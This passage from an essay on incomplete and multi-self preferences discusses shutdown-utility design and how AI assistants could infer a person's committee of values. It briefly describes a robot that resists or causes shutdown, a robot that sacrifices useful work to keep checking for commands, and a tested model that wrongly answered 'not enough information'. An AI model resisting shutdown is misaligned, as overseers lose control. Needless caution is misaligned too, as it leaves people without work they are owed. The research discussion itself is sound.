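2. It should never be worthwhile for the robot to block a shutdown she has commanded or to cause one she hasn't. Her preferences about tasks should also be independent of her preferences about shutdown. That independence makes the utility of an option a sum, with one value for being on or off and another for the task.
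3. If the value of being off were fixed, it would have to exceed the value of being on by more than any task is worth, so that the robot would obey a shutdown command. To stop the robot from shutting itself down, the value of being on would have to exceed the value of being off by just as much. Both can't be true, so the values must depend on the command. In effect, the robot gets a bonus for obeying.
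4. The bonus must be greater than anything the robot could gain from its tasks, so it has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the tasks impossible to compare, since infinity plus 3 is no less than infinity plus 5.
5. The robot should therefore compare options by obedience first and use the value of the task only to break ties. This is a lexical priority, like the priority of the first letter when you put words in alphabetical order.

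This ordering is complete but violates the continuity axiom, because no improvement in the task can make up for any loss of obedience. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon warn that a robot would have trouble learning such an ordering from examples. If the data left out the person's commands, the robot would learn to prefer being on or off, whichever the examples favoured more often. They suggest building in the priority of obedience and learning only the task values. Some algorithms look for ordered priorities in people's choices. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents one that finds the ordered list of rewards that best fits the choices.

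Strict priorities work badly under uncertainty. A robot that put "do not kill" first could not drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. The researchers acknowledge this and think shutdown is easier because the command is clear. But a robot may be unsure whether it has received a command. If it ranked gambles first by their chance of obedience, it would give up any amount of useful work to raise that chance by one in a billion, for example by repeatedly checking that it hadn't missed a message.

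### Acting for someone with several utility functions

If an assistant has learned the holidaymaker's two utility functions correctly and follows the veto rule, it will keep whichever holiday she has already booked. A travel website that preselected the town would therefore determine her holiday.

Requiring unanimity among a person's utility functions can also keep an assistant from acting. If she has ten separate concerns, and a change is equally likely to help or harm each of them, only one change in 1,024 will harm none. An assistant that isn't sure which utility functions she has, and so requires agreement among all the plausible ones, will act even less often.

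Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, treats a person who chooses differently in different circumstances as a set of selves, and recognizes a preference only if all the selves share it. He shows that in a society of such people, a vast range of ways to divide goods can be optimal, in the sense that no change would suit everyone. The existing division might remain optimal even after a new source of pollution appears.

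Mandler compares people's gains within one group of goods at a time. Suppose a planner has to divide some food and some books between two people who can't say how much food a book is worth. If the planner can judge how much each person gains from food, it can divide the food to maximize the total gain, and it can do the same with the books. The result is best whatever the exchange rate between food and books, so the planner doesn't need to know that rate. Mandler proves that there is a single best division if people's gains from each group depend only on the goods in that group and diminish as they get more. This works because the amounts of food and books are fixed. A planner deciding how much of each to buy would need the exchange rate, and so would an assistant acting for one person.

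An assistant could average the functions instead, but that would turn the holidaymaker's preference gap between the cabin and the festival into a tie, which a one-dollar difference in price would break. The average also depends on how the two functions are scaled relative to each other, which her preferences don't determine.

Or the assistant might choose any option that no other option beats on every utility function, as long as it remembers which options it has already turned down for her.

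Peter Eckersley argued in a 2019 paper on impossibility theorems and AI that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective function. He started from theorems in ethics showing that no ranking of outcomes for a population can satisfy several principles that all seem compelling. He proposed giving such systems uncertain objectives, either an incomplete ranking or a probability distribution over complete rankings, and proved lower bounds on the uncertainty the theorems imply.

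Suppose a system has a probability distribution over complete rankings, and six plausible judgments form a loop in which the first outcome is better than the second, the second better than the third, and so on until the sixth is better than the first. Every complete ranking violates at least one of these judgments, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgment must therefore have a one-in-six chance or more of being wrong according to the system.

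An assistant with such a distribution could act whenever a threshold share of the probability, such as 60 percent, favoured a change. That would prevent paralysis, but the assistant could end up going in a loop. If each of the three rankings on Alice, Bob and Carol's board has a probability of one third, then two thirds of the probability favours X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, so the assistant would switch from Z to Y to X and back to Z. By the same arithmetic, the threshold must be above two thirds to rule out loops of three options and above 99 percent to rule out loops of a hundred, so with many options a safe threshold is close to unanimity.

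An assistant built on a language model also has to notice when a preference is missing. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models that newer ones have since replaced. In one task, the models saw a person's ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles she preferred. If she ranks four items a, b, c and d, from best to worst, her ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers the bundle of a and d or the bundle of b and c. All four models almost always chose the bundle with her favourite item, even when that item was alone and the other bundle had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. In a related task, an option to answer that there was not enough information helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize gaps, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to give that answer even when there was enough.

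When the assistant notices a gap in a person's preferences, it can ask her about it, but she may have no answer, and she may not want to hear about every gap. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an assistant should not be guided by preferences alone. They think that utility functions ignore the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, and that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone affected would negotiate and agree on.

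A good travel agent, for instance, tells an undecided client that the festival may sell out, and doesn't book the cabin without asking. Neither duty depends on how the client weighs quiet against company. An assistant can follow such standards when the client's preferences don't settle a choice, but the people negotiating the standards may also have incomplete preferences, for example over how much an assistant should decide without asking.

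## Whether a learner could identify the coalition behind the choices

Suppose a learner has recovered the holidaymaker's two utility functions, one for quiet and one for company, and can predict every swap she would accept. If her mind really is a committee, the learner still doesn't know how many members it has, how much weight each has or what rule they decide by. An assistant would need those facts to work out what bargain the members would strike.

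### Coalitions that can block a choice

In a veto committee, any member can block a change alone, but in other groups several members must object together. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) represents preferences by a list of coalitions, each of which is a set of utility functions. Lottery X is at least as good as lottery Y if and only if every coalition contains some function u with E_X[u] ≥ E_Y[u]. A coalition blocks X if all its members strictly prefer Y, and X is at least as good as Y if no coalition blocks it.

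They prove that preferences have such a representation if and only if they satisfy independence and the agent likes every lottery at least as much as itself. The preferences may have gaps, loops or both. With finitely many outcomes, a short argument shows why:

1. By independence, whether a shift of probability between outcomes is an improvement depends only on its direction.
2. For each shift that is not an improvement, form a coalition of all the utility functions whose expected value falls along it. Every member objects to the shift, so the coalition blocks it.
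3. The coalition blocks no shift in any other direction, because some of its members gain or break even from that one.

This construction makes a coalition with infinitely many members for each thing the agent declines to do. Nobody would expect to find such coalitions in a mind. Further axioms simplify the structure. The table assumes independence throughout, and a compact set of prizes wherever continuity appears.

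| Added axioms | What the coalitions can look like |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two coalitions share a member |
| Continuity and transitivity | Each coalition has one member, who therefore has a veto |
| Continuity, completeness and no loops of strict preference | One member belongs to every coalition |
| Continuity, completeness and transitive strict preferences | There is only one coalition |
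| Continuity, completeness and transitivity | There is one coalition with one member |

Overlap rules out gaps because a gap between X and Y requires one coalition that unanimously prefers X and another that unanimously prefers Y, and a member of both would have to prefer each option to the other. The row with continuity and transitivity is the theorem of Dubra and colleagues. Their separating hyperplane gives a single utility function under which a given shift counts as a loss and none of the agent's improvements do, so that one function can replace a whole coalition.

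On the company board where Alice, Bob and Carol vote by majority, any two of them can block a plan. Every two such pairs share a member, so the board's preferences have no gaps, but nobody belongs to all three pairs, so the preferences can form a loop. If the rule changes so that Alice can block a plan with either of the others, but Bob and Carol can't block one without her, the board prefers one plan to another only if Alice does. Her ranking has no loops, so the board's preferences can't have any either.

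The same two utility functions can produce either a gap or a tie, depending on the rule that combines them. Suppose a patient's two functions form one coalition, so that she likes X at least as much as Y whenever either function does. She then counts treatments A and B as equally good, and also B and A- (A with a fee), although she prefers A to A-. She passes the sweetening test without a gap, because the test is valid only if indifference is transitive. To tell her apart from a patient whose utility functions each have a veto, a learner would have to ask whether she finds the treatments equal or can't compare them.

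### When prices and choices disagree

Suppose a person's mind works like the board on which Alice and one other member must agree. The person is considering two gambles, and for each gamble, each member of the mind's board has a sum of money it considers exactly as good.

| Gamble | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely small prize | $2 | $10 | $3 |
| Unlikely large prize | $1 | $8 | $8 |

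Alice and Bob prefer the gamble with the likely prize, so the person does too. But she puts a lower price on it than on the other gamble. She will sell it for anything over $3, which satisfies Alice and Carol, and she won't sell the other for less than $8.

Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this pattern, called preference reversal, in 1968, and psychologists have found it since. Hara and colleagues prove that an agent whose preferences are complete, continuous and free of loops can show it. A learner that asked people for prices could therefore reach the opposite ranking from one that watched them choose, even if nobody made a mistake.

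### Members who leave no trace

Different lists of coalitions can represent the same preferences. Adding a coalition that contains an existing one changes nothing, because if the smaller coalition has a member who agrees to a swap, so does the larger. For example, the holidaymaker's u1 (quiet) and u2 (company) each have a veto. Suppose we add a coalition of u1 and a function that scores holidays only by how much accordion music they offer. This coalition can block a swap only if both members object, and u1 would have blocked that swap alone. Her choices therefore can't show whether she has a subagent that cares about accordion music.

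Hara and colleagues had uniqueness results in a 2015 version of their paper for two cases, in which every coalition has one member or there is only one coalition. They left the general case open. Even a uniqueness result need not identify the members, as the holidaymaker's preferences show. Let u3 now be a member who cares mostly about quiet, with u3 = 0.8u1 + 0.2u2. (This is a different mixture from the even average used earlier.)

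| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum of u1 and u2 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Festival | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Seaside town | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Under the veto rule, u3 never objects unless u1 or u2 does, so no choice the holidaymaker makes, over any lottery, can reveal whether u3 exists. But if the members agree to maximize the equally weighted sum of their utilities, u3 turns a tie between the cabin and the festival into a win for the cabin. The cabin would also win a majority vote.

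Choosing a rule that ignores the scale of each utility doesn't solve this. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers maximize the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. If the members get the seaside town when they fail to agree, his rule gives u1 and u2 a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the cabin and otherwise the festival. Adding u3 raises the chance of the cabin to about 52.5 percent.

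A learner could exclude u3 by assuming that every member cares about something that no other member cares about. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, make this assumption and prove that it is equivalent to saying that no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others'. It fails for u3, because a member with u3 is indifferent whenever the members with u1 and u2 both are. The assumption gives the learner a shorter list of members, but the learner can't tell from her choices whether the list is right.

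### How many selves explain a pattern of choices

Some economists start from choices between menus of options, without gambles. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, suppose that an observer knows which single option a person picks from every possible menu, and nothing else. The observer explains the picks by a list of complete rankings, which we can think of as selves, such that at least one of them puts each pick first on its menu. With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough:

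1. Choose any option b that she does not pick from the full menu.
2. For each other option, write a ranking with that option first and b second.
3. If she picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains it.
4. If she picks b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks some option x. The ranking with x first and b second then puts b above everything on the menu.

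Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings could explain approaches zero. When N is large, someone who picked at random from each menu would therefore almost certainly seem to have N − 1 selves, the most that any pattern could require.

A short list of rankings can also mislead a learner. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest at a college tea who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With eight slices, three rankings explain all the guest's choices. For N slices, the number of rankings needed is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded up. But the guest probably has one set of wants, which includes cake and not looking greedy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this explanation depends on knowing the context, which their method leaves out.

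In their model, one self settles each menu. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, let every self take part in every decision. Each self has a ranking and a strength, and a rule combines them. The rule must be monotonic, meaning that an option can't lose because a self moves it up its ranking and changes nothing else. One such rule picks the option that has the most strength ranking it first:

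| Ranking | Strength |
|---|---|
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | 30% |
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | 30% |
| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | 40% |

This person picks pepperoni over mushroom by a vote of 70 to 30, and picks either of them over anchovy by 60 to 40. But when offered all three, she picks anchovy, because it gets 40 percent of the vote and the others get 30 percent each.

Green and Hojman prove that, under almost every monotonic rule for combining rankings, any pattern of choices can result from some set of strengths. They begin with a mind that holds every possible ranking equally strongly, so that every menu ends in a tie. Under almost every such rule, slight changes to the strengths can then break the tie on each menu in favor of any option, independently of the other menus. So choices alone can never refute the claim that a person has several selves who combine their rankings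 in this way.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves combine their preferences typically has no testable predictions unless she also limits the number of selves. In a 2012 version, under an extra assumption about scale, they found that five selves are generally enough to explain each "mistake", or departure from what a single ranking would allow. Fifty selves would then generally be enough for a person who made ten mistakes.

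Limiting the number of selves restricts the choice patterns they can produce. With two selves, three options and a monotonic rule, Green and Hojman show that a person's choices between pairs can't form a loop, and that she can't pick from the full menu an option that loses to each of the others in a pair. She can still favour a compromise. For example, someone dividing a dollar might keep all of it when the only alternative is giving away 25 cents, and also when the only alternative is an even split, but give away 25 cents when all three options are available.

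*Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) fixes both the number of selves and the rule for combining them. Each of two selves scores an option by how many others on the menu it ranks lower, and the person picks the option whose lower score is highest. Suppose one self cares about schools and the other about the commute. Flat A is near better schools and flat B is closer to work. With only these two on the menu, each flat's lower score is 0, so they tie. Adding flat C, which is worse than B on both counts but closer to work than A, raises B's lower score to 1 and leaves A's at 0, so the person picks B.

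| Flat | Score for closeness | Score for schools | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once C is added, she picks B, even though nobody would want C. Experiments have repeatedly found this attraction effect. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that if a person chooses in this way, an observer can recover both selves' rankings, except for which self holds which ranking and how they order options that don't affect the choice. A learner fitting a single reward would treat her switch to B as noise, but here it is evidence about the selves. The recovery still depends on assuming the right number of selves and the right choice rule, and the result doesn't show that real people follow this rule.

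### When the learner doesn't know what counts as a mistake

All these results assume that the selves and their rule fully determine what a person does, so she never makes a mistake. Real people make mistakes, so a learner has to separate what someone wants from how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, whatever process turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

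Suppose the patient keeps treatment A when offered B, and keeps B when offered A. The following explanations all fit perfectly:

| What she wants | How she turns it into choices |
|---|---|
| Two members want different things | Each member has a veto |
| She likes A slightly more than B | She overvalues whatever she has |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | She always takes the best available action |
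| She wants the opposite of everything she does | She always takes the worst available action |
| She wants nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last three, even though they look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Any program for one of the sensible explanations can generate her behaviour, and a few extra lines convert that behaviour into any of the last three, so none of those can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanations are much longer, because a program has to state exactly how large each human bias is and when it occurs.

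Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't even determine whether the person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and takes only a few more symbols to write down. A learner that assumes nothing about the person's rationality also can't protect itself by being cautious, because whatever it does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the learner at least half the greatest possible loss.

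This applies even if the learner knows what she would do in every situation, so observing more choices of the same kind can't help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People who judge one another's mistakes often agree, so they must share assumptions like these. For the patient, a learner would have to assume either that refusing both swaps is reasonable or that it is a bias, and this assumption would determine whether it found a committee or status quo bias.

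### Evidence other than choices

Knowing more about the context can rule out some explanations. If the guest takes the largest slice when nobody is watching, the learner can stop looking for three selves. How a person reaches a decision could also help to identify her rule. Under a strict veto, she could reject an option after one objection, whereas adding up weighted scores requires all the scores. A record of what she examined before deciding might distinguish the two rules, provided she decides the way her committee would.

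Evidence from the brain might show whether a person has several sets of values. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe a rival model with only one set, in which the brain divides each value by a factor that depends on the context and then adds random error. A larger factor makes mistakes more common. Suppose that after this division, the difference in value between two options is as large as the typical error, so that a person picks the better one 84 percent of the time. If the context doubles the factor, she does so only 69 percent of the time. Her choices would then vary with the context even though she has one set of values. Measurements of brain activity could test whether such a factor changes when the choices do, which would bear on Wentworth's bet that an AI scanning a brain would find several optimizers negotiating.

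Researchers can go further with an artificial network, because they can switch off a part and repeat the same choice. Suppose the holidaymaker were a network with u1, u2 and u3 as parts. With u1 working, she swaps the town for a gamble between the cabin and the festival only if the cabin has at least a 40 percent chance. Without u1, a chance of one third would be enough, a limit set by u3. As long as the parts used vetoes, switching off u3 alone would change nothing, because u1 would still require 40 percent. Switching off both u1 and u3 would remove both limits, and she would swap the town even for the festival alone. Researchers could therefore find u3 by switching off parts in combination.

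A learner could identify the members' weights by observing agreements between a few members at a time. Suppose the holidaymaker has separate members for quiet, company and money. If two holidays offer equal company, only quiet and money are at stake, and she may always be willing to pay $50 for an extra point of quiet. If they offer equal quiet, she may always be willing to pay $80 for an extra point of company. Baucells and Samet assume that if two groups with no members in common both like X at least as much as Y, so does the combined group. They prove that if overlapping groups each have complete preferences, so does the group they make up together, and the smaller groups' weights determine its weights. A point of company must then count 1.6 times as much as a point of quiet, so she would prefer the festival to the cabin at the same price.

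The learner can test this. If she still can't rank the cabin against the festival, either she has no fixed price for quiet or for company, or her concerns don't combine in this way. *Multiperson utility*, by Manel Baucells and Lloyd Shapley, shows that a group of n members needs only n − 1 pairwise agreements, as long as they connect everyone. The method works only if no member's utility is a mixture of the others', so the learner can't use it to find u3.

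Economists who study households face a similar problem, since they see what a family buys but not who consumes it or how the family decides. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, assume only that a group spends its money without waste. In general, the group's purchases aren't enough to recover its members' preferences and decision process. Recovery is more likely to be possible if, for each member, there is at least one good that member doesn't consume. A learner could look for the same thing in a person, such as purchases that matter to her wish for quiet but not to her wish for company.

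### Serving the members, their bargain or the person

Even a learner that had identified the coalition would have to decide what to do with it. That choice would be hard in Kaj Sotala's example of Eric, where one part of Eric agrees to every request while other parts use avoidance and exhaustion to keep further requests away.

An assistant that served the members would never act against any of them, so the member that agrees to everything could still veto refusing a request. If the assistant tried to be fair to the members, it would need to know how many there were. *Fairness for multi-self agents* (2023) studies the related question of how to divide goods among people who each have several selves. It shows that some efficient divisions give every self of every person a fair share, and that some of these also leave nobody envying anyone else, but only under one way of combining each person's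 selves into a complete ranking. Satisfying every self is therefore a different aim from satisfying a single combined ranking, though one division can sometimes do both.

If the assistant instead carried out the bargain that the members of Eric's committee would strike, Eric might refuse some requests in return for less avoidance and exhaustion, and all of the members could gain. But the assistant would have to choose the members' weights and guess what would happen if they failed to agree, and it would be enforcing an agreement that nobody had made. The part that learned in childhood that disagreement is dangerous would still influence the outcome in proportion to its strength.

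Eric might think, on reflection, that this part deserves no say. Economists have long proposed satisfying "informed" or "laundered" preferences, the ones a person would have after correcting her mistakes. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* argues that this approach can't deal properly with a person's autonomy, and that treating her as several selves is more promising. It also distinguishes values from preferences, which things other than persons can have.

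People's considered views are also unstable evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which people sometimes reversed their opinion of which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational after hearing arguments about it, and another in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values.

The assistant might try to avoid choosing among explanations. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman work out every set of preferences that could explain a person's choices and calculate the most and the least that a change could benefit her. An assistant could follow the rule of acting only when the smallest possible benefit is positive. This works if the list of explanations is limited. If it includes every pair of reward and planner that Armstrong and Mindermann allow, any change that could help her could also harm her, so the assistant would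 never act.

So the assistant would need to ask Eric which of his reactions he regards as mistakes, and his answer may depend on which part of him is in control. When he is exhausted, he might say that he only wants people to leave him alone.
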